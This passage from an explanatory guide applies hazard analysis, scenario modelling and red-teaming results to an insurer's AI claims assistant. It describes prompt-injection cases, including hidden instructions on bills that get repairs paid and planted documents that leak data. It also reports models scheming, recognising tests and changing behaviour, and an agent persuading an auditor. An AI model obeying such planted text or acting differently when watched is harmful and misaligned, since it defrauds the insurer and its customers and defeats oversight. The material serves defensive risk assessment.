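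The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analyses missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Counted as distinct hazards, FMEA found 19, and STPA found 11 of those 19, or about 58%. If STPA found the same share of all hazards, the total would be

22 × 19 / 11 = 38

This would mean that both analyses missed about eight hazards. The calculation assumes that one method's chance of finding a hazard doesn't depend on whether the other finds it. Some hazards are probably obvious to everyone, which would make the estimate of 38 too low.

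Neither analysis found any hazard from human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input. That explanation is not very convincing, particularly after the Tempe crash, because the system issues a warning and waits for a driver to react.

The study found no major difference in the types of hazard each method identified. STPA gave more detailed causes, while FMEA gave a ranking. With one analyst per method and one system, the differences could come from the analysts as much as from the methods. The results support doing a second analysis with a different method and a different person, but they don't establish which method is better. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favored STPA, but compared it with functional hazard analysis, not FMEA.

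Mylius tried STPA on a more advanced kind of AI system. In the scenario, an AI company uses an agent for its own research but can't be sure the agent won't try to send secret code outside the company. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

The STPA made explicit several human, organisational and feedback problems that a fuller safety case would need to address. For example, the agent might persuade a human auditor to approve malicious work, security staff might lack the authority to shut the agent down when managers want results, or nobody might check whether a memory reset had worked. The earlier sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same problems. The study is therefore better evidence for searching systematically than for choosing STPA over HAZOP.

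### Do methods for machine parts suit AI?

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI because they come from hardware engineering. Relays fail at random, and engineers can measure how often each type fails. Software failures are systematic, meaning that the same flaw causes the same failure whenever the right conditions occur, until somebody changes the design.

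A second relay is therefore a good backup for the first, but a second copy of the claims assistant would probably misread the same kroner bills.

Khlaaf adds that machine learning makes the problem worse. Developers design how a model learns, but not what it learns, so they can't work out its behaviour from the design. Because FMEA focuses on parts, it also leaves out failures that emerge from the system as a whole.

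The lack of failure rates makes scoring difficult. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example of an extended FMEA in which an AI system learns to deceive the people who train it. The entry for how often this occurs is "Low but non-zero". That may be all anyone can justify saying, but it can't be meaningfully multiplied by a severity rating.

Khlaaf proposes that assessors first define an operational design domain, an idea from self-driving cars that describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm. For AI systems, Khlaaf's domain covers the application, the people involved, the routes by which data enter and leave, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the organisation's assets. Assessors have to consider every category,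 even if they see no risk in it.

A general-purpose model would need a separate assessment for each intended use. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard assessment for a "generic" aircraft.

The insurer could define its domain as bills in euros for property damage, up to €1,000. The assistant should then pass kroner bills and injury claims to a person. To do this, it must recognise when a claim is outside the domain, so the team has to test it on claims inside and outside the domain. A bill with white text could still meet every condition, and so could the plumber's bill that the assistant wrongly refuses. However, reviewing the routes by which data enter would at least make the team ask what else a bill can contain.

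Khlaaf's criticism is more convincing for the scores than for the lists of failures. In Sulaman and colleagues' study, FMEA found many software hazards without any measured failure rates. Pan and colleagues argue that engineers can adapt FMEA to AI by applying it at four levels: technical components, the loop in which an agent acts and checks its work, the agent's behavior, and the wider network and its governance. Their version includes adversarial causes, counts changes to the software or its rules as repairs, and treats old evidence as expired when the model or its tools change.

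The two positions overlap. Pan and colleagues also require a defined operating envelope, and Khlaaf accepts FMEA for components within a broader assessment. The insurer could reasonably use FMEA for its mailbox, payment check and payment system, then HAZOP and STPA for the assistant's decisions and the people around it. Threat modelling would still belong in the safety assessment, since Khlaaf treats a threat as one kind of hazard.

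### When a system has no fixed list of functions

The methods are harder to apply to a general-purpose model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers originally developed techniques such as HAZOP and FMEA for bounded, deterministic systems. The most advanced AI models have many possible uses and complex interactions that are difficult to analyze with these techniques. Records of past incidents are of limited help because they can't include failures that haven't happened yet. Ziosi and colleagues treat identifying unprecedented risks as an unsolved problem.

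The insurer has an easier task than the company that supplies its model, which can't analyse every use that its customers might invent. The insurer can list what the assistant is supposed to do and apply guide words to each function, but the assistant may also have abilities that the insurer doesn't need and has never listed. Applying "other than" to the function "read the bill" may not reveal everything else the model could do with access to a mailbox and a payment system.

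Ziosi and colleagues also find that many developers' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and cover the tools and access it receives in use less systematically. The supplier may therefore test the model without the insurer's payment system, while the insurer studies that system but knows little about the model. Unless the two companies examine the combined system together, a failure that depends on both parts could be missing from both companies' registers.

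## How is a risk scenario built and given a likelihood?

The insurer's team now has a list of candidate risks, such as "a hidden instruction gets an excluded repair paid". The team can't sensibly score that entry until it has estimated how often anyone tries this, how often it works and how much money is lost. To do this, it uses scenario analysis, writing out the chain of events from the hazard to the harm and estimating each link separately.

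### Writing the chain

According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a complete scenario names the hazard or threat that starts it, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the safeguards that could stop them and the final harm. The analyst then estimates likelihood and severity. The paper argues that building scenarios and making estimates should be done together. Analysts who skip the scenario tend to estimate whatever they have data for, and a scenario with no estimates is little help in choosing between safeguards.

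In one edge case, firefighters break down a customer's door to get to a fire in the flat next door. The policy covers this, but the assistant sometimes mistakes it for deliberate damage, which the policy excludes, and refuses the claim. Some customers complain and an employee corrects the mistake, but others give up and pay for the door themselves.

| Step | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
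| Hazard | A customer claims for a door that firefighters broke | 10 times a year |
| Failure | The assistant refuses the claim | 30% of these claims |
| Failed safeguard | The customer doesn't complain, so nobody notices | 50% of these refusals |
| Harm | The customer pays for the door | €800 each |

The expected loss per year is

10 × 0.3 × 0.5 × €800 = €1,200

Each percentage is conditional on the steps before it. The 50% applies to customers with this unusual claim whom the assistant has refused, and they may be less sure of their rights than other customers. If the team used the complaint rate for all refusals instead, its estimate could be wrong even with excellent data.

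The next step is to state the uncertainty. Suppose the 30% comes from a test in which the assistant refused 6 of 20 such claims. With so few claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%, so the yearly loss could be from about €480 to €2,170, even if the other estimates are right.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask experts for a best guess and a range for every step of a risk scenario. A computer then picks a random value from each range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a range of possible losses with a probability for each part of it.

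Finally, the team checks which measure would interrupt the chain of events. More examples of broken doors might reduce the 30%. Alternatively, an employee could review every refusal, so that errors are corrected even if nobody complains. This would also help the customer whose plumber's bill the assistant refused because of an exclusion that doesn't exist. Safeguards near the end of a chain can often stop failures that began in ways nobody listed.

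### Hidden instructions, counted two ways

The chain for an attack starts with somebody's decision to attack, which makes the first number much harder to estimate. Suppose the insurer faces four attack campaigns a year. In each, somebody sends 50 documents with hidden instructions, and each document has a 2% chance of success. If every success leads to one payment of €1,000, the yearly loss is

4 × 50 × 0.02 × €1,000 = €4,000

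This calculation leaves out what an attacker would probably do after a success, which is to use the same trick again. Suppose the first success in a campaign leads to 200 payments of €1,000 before anyone at the insurer notices. By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance that at least one of the 50 documents works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The yearly loss is then

4 × 0.636 × 200 × €1,000 ≈ €509,000

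This is 127 times the first figure, although the number of attacks and the assistant's resistance to them are the same. *AgentCanary* (2026), which tested AI agents in working software environments, gives some support to the assumption of reuse. It points out that an attacker has to plant an instruction in a shared document only once, and agents can then trigger it repeatedly. The closest equivalent here is a repair firm's standard bill, which many customers forward. However, the figure of 200 payments is a guess.

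The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Yearly loss |
|---|---|
| None | €509,000 |
| 1% success per document instead of 2% | €316,000 |
| 2 campaigns instead of 4 | €254,000 |
| 20 payments after a success instead of 200 | €51,000 |
| Each campaign uses one wording, which works on every document or on none | €16,000 |
| No reuse | €4,000 |

Halving the success rate per document reduces the loss by only 38%, because an attacker with 50 attempts still has a good chance of succeeding at least once. The number of payments after a success matters more, because the loss is proportional to it.

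The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that documents succeed or fail independently. If each campaign relies on a single wording that either always or never works, and 2% of wordings work, then only 2% of campaigns succeed instead of 64%. The actual rate is probably somewhere in between. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, about 2% of first attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded, and attackers with up to 64 attempts succeeded on 31% of tasks. A 31% chance per campaign would put the yearly loss at about €248,000.

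The 2% could be badly wrong, even if it comes from a published test. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a model with a reported attack success rate of 62.8% and measured 0%. The model reached the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and never followed it. But by the rule of three, no successes in 41 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, so this result would not rule out 2%.

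The insurer could make the assistant harder to fool or notice successful attacks sooner. Suppose an attacker who has found a working trick submits 20 of the roughly 3,850 claims that arrive each week, and an employee checks 100 random paid claims a week against the policy. Each week's sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the attacker's claims. The employee can recognize the fraud without seeing the white text because the bill is plainly for an excluded repair. On average, the employee would discover the fraud after about 49 payments instead of 200. The yearly loss would fall to about €125,000, a bigger reduction than halving the success rate per document would achieve.

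Checking paid claims does not help the customer with the broken door, because the assistant refused that claim. The losses also fall on different people, with customers bearing the €1,200 and the insurer the €509,000. Ranking the scenarios by money alone would put the hidden instructions far ahead, but a regulator concerned with harm to customers might care more about the refused claim.

### The worst plausible case

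The €509,000 figure is an average over many years, but emergency planners often need to know how bad a single event could be. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. Officials assess each risk as a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes as the worst plausible form the risk could take, leaving aside highly unlikely variations.

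This rule is meant to stop officials from comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to government guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The scenario must be challenging but plausible, and officials must base it on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate data or past events.

The UK government's *Health security risk assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* uses a similar method and stresses that the scenario is not a prediction of what is most likely to happen. Officials first write the scenario, then use a scale of 1 to 5 to score its likelihood of occurring within five years and its impact on health, health care, the economy and society. For the national register, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* gives the five likelihood bands as below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%.

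For the claims assistant, a reasonable worst case might be that a working instruction spreads on social media over Christmas, and 2,000 customers each use it once before anyone suspends payments. That would cost up to €2 million. The team would then estimate the likelihood of this scenario. It shouldn't use the likelihood that some campaign succeeds during the year, which is about 98% under the earlier assumptions, because nearly all of those successes would be much smaller.

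The method makes very different risks easier to compare, but someone has to decide which variations are too unlikely to include. A team that had not considered social media might have stopped at 200 payments and sincerely called that the worst plausible case.

### Starting from ruin

Bank supervisors require stress tests, in which a bank calculates how it would cope with a fixed scenario such as a severe recession. In a reverse stress test, the bank assumes it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure.

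Suppose the insurer would have to close its home insurance business if the assistant lost €5 million in a year. Each payment is at most €1,000, so a loss that large would take at least 5,000 wrongful payments, or one in every 40 claims. Ordinary misreadings, which cost €100,000 a year in the earlier example, are very unlikely to cause it. Separate fraudsters are also unlikely to cause it, because it would take 25 successful campaigns of 200 payments each.

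The team has to look for a cause that affects thousands of claims and goes unnoticed for months. A large repair firm could put a hidden instruction in its standard bill, or a software update could make the assistant ignore an exclusion. In either case, a weekly limit on total automatic payments would help. After that, an employee would have to approve any further payments. The limit would also help with causes the team hasn't thought of, and the team can set it without knowing how often attacks occur.

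However, a reverse stress test doesn't show how likely ruin is. The team still needs a likelihood to compare this risk with others in the register.

### How researchers apply these methods to advanced AI

Engineers in nuclear power and spaceflight use probabilistic risk assessment, which traces sequences of failures and estimates how likely each one is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) modifies this method for general-purpose AI systems, which have no fixed list of parts that can fail.

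Their assessors instead work through a list of the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect. They imagine each item at the highest level plausible for that system while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm would become possible. They can trace a path forwards from a capability to a harm, or backwards from a harm to its causes.

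In one of their examples, which is similar to the hidden instruction, an attacker plants instructions in a document that the system stores. An ordinary question later causes the system to retrieve the document and send private data to the attacker.

The assessors give each scenario a severity from 1 to 6 and a likelihood from 0 to 8. The likelihood bands are very wide. The highest covers odds between 1:1 and 1:10, and the lowest covers odds worse than one in a trillion. Wisakanto and colleagues consider exact probabilities unjustified for events that have never happened. To estimate the likelihood of misuse, for example, assessors can multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that somebody misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse leads to harm. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A table then converts severity and likelihood into a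 risk level from 0 to 9.

If assessors disagree widely, they compare their assumptions and then use the highest estimate that remains. The summary shows the highest risk level in each category, not the average. Using the highest values makes it harder to overlook a serious risk, but one overly pessimistic estimate can determine the result.

Expert reviewers liked how the method breaks scenarios into steps and documents uncertainty. Their approval doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, and Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for rare or unprecedented events are very hard to check. Their spreadsheet tool was still in initial user testing.

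Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, carried out a fuller trial of the approach that uses ranges and simulation. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments, and calculated the yearly damage from each as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

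They first estimated these numbers for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, then estimated how the numbers would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular hacking problems. For one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates, discussed their differences and estimated again.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. The experts also made mistakes. One gave an estimate that was only a third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure.

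The researchers also had a language model make estimates in the role of five different experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human and AI estimates of the overall increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

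The insurer should expect the same pattern. Its team can measure the success rate per document by testing, but the yearly loss is proportional to both the number of campaigns and the number of payments after a success.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on which type of model suits which risk. Most current models assume that their estimates are independent of one another, usually without justification. Checking this assumption pair by pair quickly becomes laborious, because five estimates form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Past incidents are a poor test of the models because reports of damage vary widely and often don't record what the AI system contributed.

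### When scores put risks in the wrong order

Many organisations skip these calculations and multiply two scores, as AESIA does. Ziosi and colleagues list risk matrices, which are grids of likelihood and consequence, among the common techniques. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that they can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

On AESIA's scale, a very likely nuisance can score 3 × 2 = 6, while an unlikely catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5. Suppose the nuisance happens ten times a year and costs €2,000 each time, and the catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening in a year and would cost €5 million. The expected annual loss is €20,000 for the nuisance and €100,000 for the catastrophe, yet the nuisance gets the higher score.

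A register can also rank the broken door and the hidden instruction equally, although their expected yearly losses differ by a factor of more than 400. At least one unnoticed refusal and at least one successful campaign are both likely in any year, so both risks get a probability score of 3. If the team scores impact by the size of a single loss, €800 and €1,000 will probably get the same impact score as well.

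Scores of 5 and 6 are both above the limit of 4, so the company has to respond to both risks regardless of their order. The order still matters if the company can't deal with everything at once.

A better solution is a scale on which each level is ten times the one below. The team can then add levels instead of multiplying them. An event that happens ten times a year (10¹) and costs €1,000 (10³) gets 1 + 3 = 4. An event that has a 1% chance per year (10⁻²) and would cost €10 million (10⁷) gets −2 + 7 = 5, so it correctly ranks first. These scores are still rough, because two risks on the same level can differ almost tenfold.

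Some industries require safeguards against the very worst outcomes, however unlikely those outcomes are. An airliner, for example, must be able to climb safely after an engine fails at the most critical moment of take-off. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine fixed requirements like this with estimates of probability. The paper recommends the same for advanced AI but concedes that developers can't yet guarantee that the models themselves meet such requirements. The insurer can make the more modest guarantee that payments will stay within the weekly limit, because an ordinary program outside the model can enforce it.

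### Why detailed stories seem likely

A well-written scenario can also mislead the people who score it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though the second event can't be more likely than the first. The invasion made the story more believable by supplying a reason for the break.

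In the same way, a story about a criminal gang that sells invisible instructions to policyholders might wrongly get a higher likelihood than the plain entry "somebody tricks the assistant into paying". Estimating each step separately makes this error less likely. If five steps each have an 80% chance, the chance of all five happening is only 33%.

But this correction can lead a team to underestimate the risk if it writes one detailed scenario and uses that probability for the whole row. The 33% applies to only one route. An attacker could cause the same harm by, for example, putting the instruction in black letters, in a photograph or in the text of the email. If the routes are rare and separate, the team can add their probabilities to estimate the total.

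### Are guesses about attackers worth having?

The most basic objection is that nobody knows how many people will attack the assistant. Asking more experts doesn't necessarily solve this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on the severity of AI risks, and it cautions that the averages describe their beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Readers may also trust a number because it looks precise. Someone who sees "€509,000" may think the insurer knows far more than it does. Changing only how strongly the documents in a campaign succeed or fail together moves the loss from €16,000 to as much as €800,000, which is the loss if every campaign succeeds.

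Murray and colleagues reply, in their paper on the method, that people can at least discover that a number was wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays the same, its builders can look for the mistake. That is much harder if they only predicted a "significant" rise. Separate estimates also show which step two experts disagree about. Jackson and colleagues add that building the model is useful even before it has numbers, because it exposes assumptions and missing evidence. For example, the insurer's team might never have asked what happens after the first success without writing out the chain.

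The team can also calculate how many attacks would make a safeguard worth its cost. Suppose each of the 5,200 checks a year costs €10, for a total of €52,000. Under the earlier assumptions, the checks save 151 payments in each successful campaign, or about €96,000 per campaign on average. They therefore pay for themselves if there is at least one campaign roughly every two years, so the team doesn't need to know whether the true number is one a year or four.

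If each campaign instead relies on one wording that works either always or never, the checks save only about €3,000 per campaign on average, and the insurer would need to face about 17 campaigns a year to justify their cost. Whether the checks are worthwhile may therefore depend less on the number of attackers than on whether a second attempt has a real chance after the first one fails. The team can test this by attacking the assistant.

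## How do the results of adversarial testing enter the register?

Adversarial testing is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. In red teaming, people or programs carry out this search by acting as attackers. The insurer's team needs such a test to check its guess that hidden instructions succeed in 2% of the documents that contain them.

### From a scenario to a test

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, divides the work into eight phases in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026). The table applies these phases to the hidden instruction on a repair bill.

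| Phase | What the insurer's team could do |
|---|---|
| Planning | Decide who the attacker is, what counts as success and how many attempts to make |
| Reconnaissance | Find out what an outsider can learn about the assistant, for instance from its refusal letters |
| Attack surface mapping | List every route by which a customer's text reaches the assistant |
| Exploitation | Send bills with hidden instructions to a copy of the system |
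| Persistence | Send the successful bills again and see whether they still work |
| Impact assessment | Estimate how many payments an attacker could get before anyone notices |
| Reporting | Record the attempts, the successes and the version of the model |
| Remediation | Add measures, attack again and score the remaining risk |

The copy should be complete except that it has no access to real payments or outside email, so that the test can't reach strangers as AISI's did. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, has testers try individual prompts and then attack the whole system. The insurer needs both steps, because a wrong payment depends on the assistant, the second program and the payment system together.

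During planning, the team writes a threat model in which the attacker is a dishonest customer who knows nothing about the software, can send 50 documents, and sees the decision on each one. An attempt succeeds if the copy issues a payment order for an excluded repair. The team also sends every bill without the hidden instruction, because a payment that the assistant would have made anyway does not show that the instruction worked.

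What an attack success rate measures depends on how many answers the testers collect and which ones they judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack method and 31% for an older one. The researchers collected 392 answers to each harmful request with the new method and judged only the most promising one, but they collected just one answer per request with the old method. Over 392 answers, even a request with a 1% chance of success per answer will succeed at least once 98% of the time, so the two rates don't show which method is better.

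Grading mistakes can distort the rate too. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

tα + f(1 − α)

If 2% of attacks succeed, and a language model judging the results detects 90% of the successes but also counts 5% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. The insurer can avoid most of this error by checking the log for a payment order instead of asking a language model whether the attack worked.

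The wording of the testers' task also affects what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions differed in thirteen ways. It also reports an experiment in which a language model carried out 22,500 attacks using the same method but different instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a risk very broadly or very precisely than when they were moderately specific. Success rates were also higher when the instructions included examples, and lower when they explicitly defined the harm. The insurer could therefore give the attackers examples and keep its exact definition of success for the graders, although people may not respond to instructions as the model did. The task also limits which harms testers find, since those trying to obtain money are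 unlikely to notice a wrongful refusal.

### People, programs and open competitions

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 security challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal protected information. People who used programs for at least part of the work solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, while those who worked by hand solved 47.6%. Programs did best when the solution required trying many variations. On some challenges that called for a creative idea, people who succeeded by hand were often about five times as fast as those who used programs.

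The users chose their own methods, so those who wrote programs may have been more skilled or determined. Still, the pattern suggests a sensible division of labour. A fraud investigator might think of disguising an estimate as a bill, and a program could then try a thousand versions of it. Microsoft also looks for ideas outside the company through its External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities and regional experts, according to *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026).

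An open competition brings in far more people, and prizes give them a reason to keep trying. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in spring 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 simulated scenarios, including medical records and shopping. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 succeeded. That was only about 3.4%, but participants repeatedly got every agent to take every forbidden action on the competition's list.

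Both results can be true because there were so many attempts. With 22 × 44 = 968 combinations of agent and scenario, each combination received about 1,860 attempts on average. At 3.4% per attempt, that is an average of more than 60 successes per combination. Even a combination with a success rate of 0.3%, less than a tenth of the average, would have a 99.6% chance of at least one success in 1,860 independent attempts.

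The competition's organisers also calculated the success rate per session, in which a participant could make several attempts. It was 12.7% overall and 27.1% for indirect injections, the kind the insurer mostly faces. A company could truthfully enter 3.4%, 12.7% or 100% in its register for the same competition, so the entry needs to state the unit.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also gave no hint of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants fooled Gemini in all 37 main scenarios but Opus in only 13.

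Opus received about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, participants should have succeeded in about 30 scenarios. They didn't spread their attempts evenly, but the difference between that estimate and the actual number suggests that Opus was much harder to fool in some scenarios than in others. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found an even wider spread for a single open model, gpt-oss-20b. In 50 contests for each of 21 scenarios, attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and never in three.

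This is another reason for the insurer not to copy a model's published success rate into its own register. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition also had an unrealistic advantage, because they could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues stress that their rates are not estimates of how often attacks happen in the real world.

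Competitions are more useful to the insurer as a source of attacks. One template, in which the attacker told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had worked on Opus also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, so a team with little experience could start with attacks that had worked on the strongest models.

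### Two new rows

Suppose the insurer's team chooses 20 excluded repairs and makes 50 attempts on each, revising the bill after every refusal. Of the 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed, which matches the guess of 2%. But the successes came from only six of the 20 repairs, whereas independent attempts would have succeeded on about 13. If each repair represents one attack campaign, 30% of campaigns succeed instead of the 64% that the team had calculated. With only 20 campaigns, the true figure could be from 12% to 54%.

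The team also resends the successful bills, and half of them still work. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again. The assumption that attackers will reuse a trick therefore seems reasonable.

To turn these results into scores, the team has to define its scales. A probability score of 1 means less than a 10% chance per year, 2 means 10% to 50%, and 3 means more than 50%. For financial losses, an impact score of 1 means up to €10,000 per event, and the maximum rises tenfold with each further level. With the assumed four campaigns a year, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, which gives a probability score of 3. A success leads to about 200 payments of €1,000, or €200,000 in total, which gives an impact score of 3. The risk therefore scores 3 × 3 = 9.

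The team responds by no longer letting the assistant decide whether to pay. The assistant now only fills in a form with the type of repair, the amount and the currency, and an ordinary program compares the form with the policy and decides. Dziemian and colleagues recommend separating untrusted text from control of the system in this way. A hidden instruction could still make the assistant enter the wrong repair, so an employee also checks 100 paid claims a week. The team estimated earlier that these checks reduce the average number of payments after a successful attack from 200 to 49.

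The testers then attack again, knowing about the new measures. This matters because published defences performed far worse against attackers who adapted to them, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

Suppose none of the 20 new campaigns succeeds. The true success rate could still be as high as 14% per campaign, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. With four campaigns a year, the chance of at least one success could then be as high as 45%. This justifies a probability rating of 2, but not 1. For a rating of 1, the team would need 114 campaigns without a success, or 5,700 attempts, which is realistic only with a program. The impact rating falls to 2 because 49 payments cost at most €49,000, so the score is 2 × 2 = 4.

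The other new row covers unusual but valid claims that the assistant refuses. The team replays last year's claims and has an employee reread every refusal. Four of the refusals cite an exclusion that the policy doesn't contain. In the earlier test with claims for doors broken by firefighters, the assistant refused 6 of 20, which implies about three more wrongful refusals a year. The team gives this risk a probability of 3 and an impact of 3, the same impact it had already given unequal treatment.

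An ordinary program can block any refusal that cites a non-existent exclusion, and an employee can review the others before they go out. To test the reviewers, the team mixes 200 wrong refusals into their normal work. If the reviewers correct all 200, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the share they miss. Even if the assistant refused 54% of the ten broken-door claims a year, the top of the range, a refusal would get past the reviewers in fewer than one year in ten, so the probability score falls to 1.

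| | Hidden instruction gets an excluded repair paid | Valid but unusual claim refused |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Evidence before | 20 of 1,000 attempts and 6 of 20 campaigns succeeded | 4 invented exclusions in last year's claims; 6 of 20 broken-door claims refused |
| Measures | Ordinary program decides on payment; employee checks 100 paid claims a week | Program blocks invented exclusions; employee reviews other refusals |
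| Evidence after | 0 of 1,000 attempts and 0 of 20 campaigns succeeded | Reviewers corrected 200 of 200 planted errors |
| Score after (residual risk) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Owner | Head of claims | Head of customer service |
| Review if | The model or payment software changes, an attack succeeds, or more than two campaigns occur in six months | The model changes, the insurer launches a new policy, or a reviewer misses a planted error |

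The insurer accepts both residual risks because neither score is above 4. The first score depends on an assumption of four campaigns a year, which the test did not check.

Testing can also reveal a risk that needs its own row. Suppose a tester writes a repair firm's bill that makes the assistant email the customer's bank details to a stranger. Raising the score for excluded repairs would not address this, because the victim and the necessary controls are different. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies build new risk models when open-ended red teaming uncovers a new risk. It scored Nvidia's use of red-team findings at 10%, because Nvidia's framework covered only risks specified in advance.

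### When a good result is misleading

The 20 clean campaigns provide no evidence about attacks that the testers didn't think of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low, since testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources. The people on the team, the number of rounds and the tools available can all change the result.

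Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared the scope, structure and criteria of red-teaming exercises in industry and the research literature. They found red teaming valuable but poorly defined, and argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A register entry that contains only the words "red-teamed in March" would fit that description. The insurer's entry gives the number of campaigns, so a sceptical reader can see that 20 is fairly few.

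A good result can also mislead if the model recognised that it was being tested, as a model usually could in OpenAI's replay study. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic research that looked inside a model for signs of this recognition and found them in about 26% of problems from a widely used programming test, but in under 1% of real conversations.

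Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of some behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and a company wants the rate in use to be at most 10%. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the rate in use is 5% + 20% = 25%, so the model fails the requirement it seemed to meet. Repeating the same test can't reveal the problem, because every run has the same artificial setting.

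It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In simulated robot tasks, *SayDo* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it appeared to suspect a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, or the most obviously dangerous tasks may also have looked the most like tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which it had little or no effect on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because it seemed to recognise its test.

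The insurer can't correct its score for an effect of unknown size, but it can make the test harder to recognise by adding hidden instructions to copies of real claims. The human reviewers may also be more careful if they know somebody has planted errors that week.

An accurate test result can go out of date when the model changes. Dziemian and colleagues tried the same attacks on two versions of Google's model, and 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. The new version was safer in this case, but an insurer that had tested only one version would have been wrong about the other. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, points out that a supplier's update can change how a product behaves even if the company using the model hasn't changed its own software.

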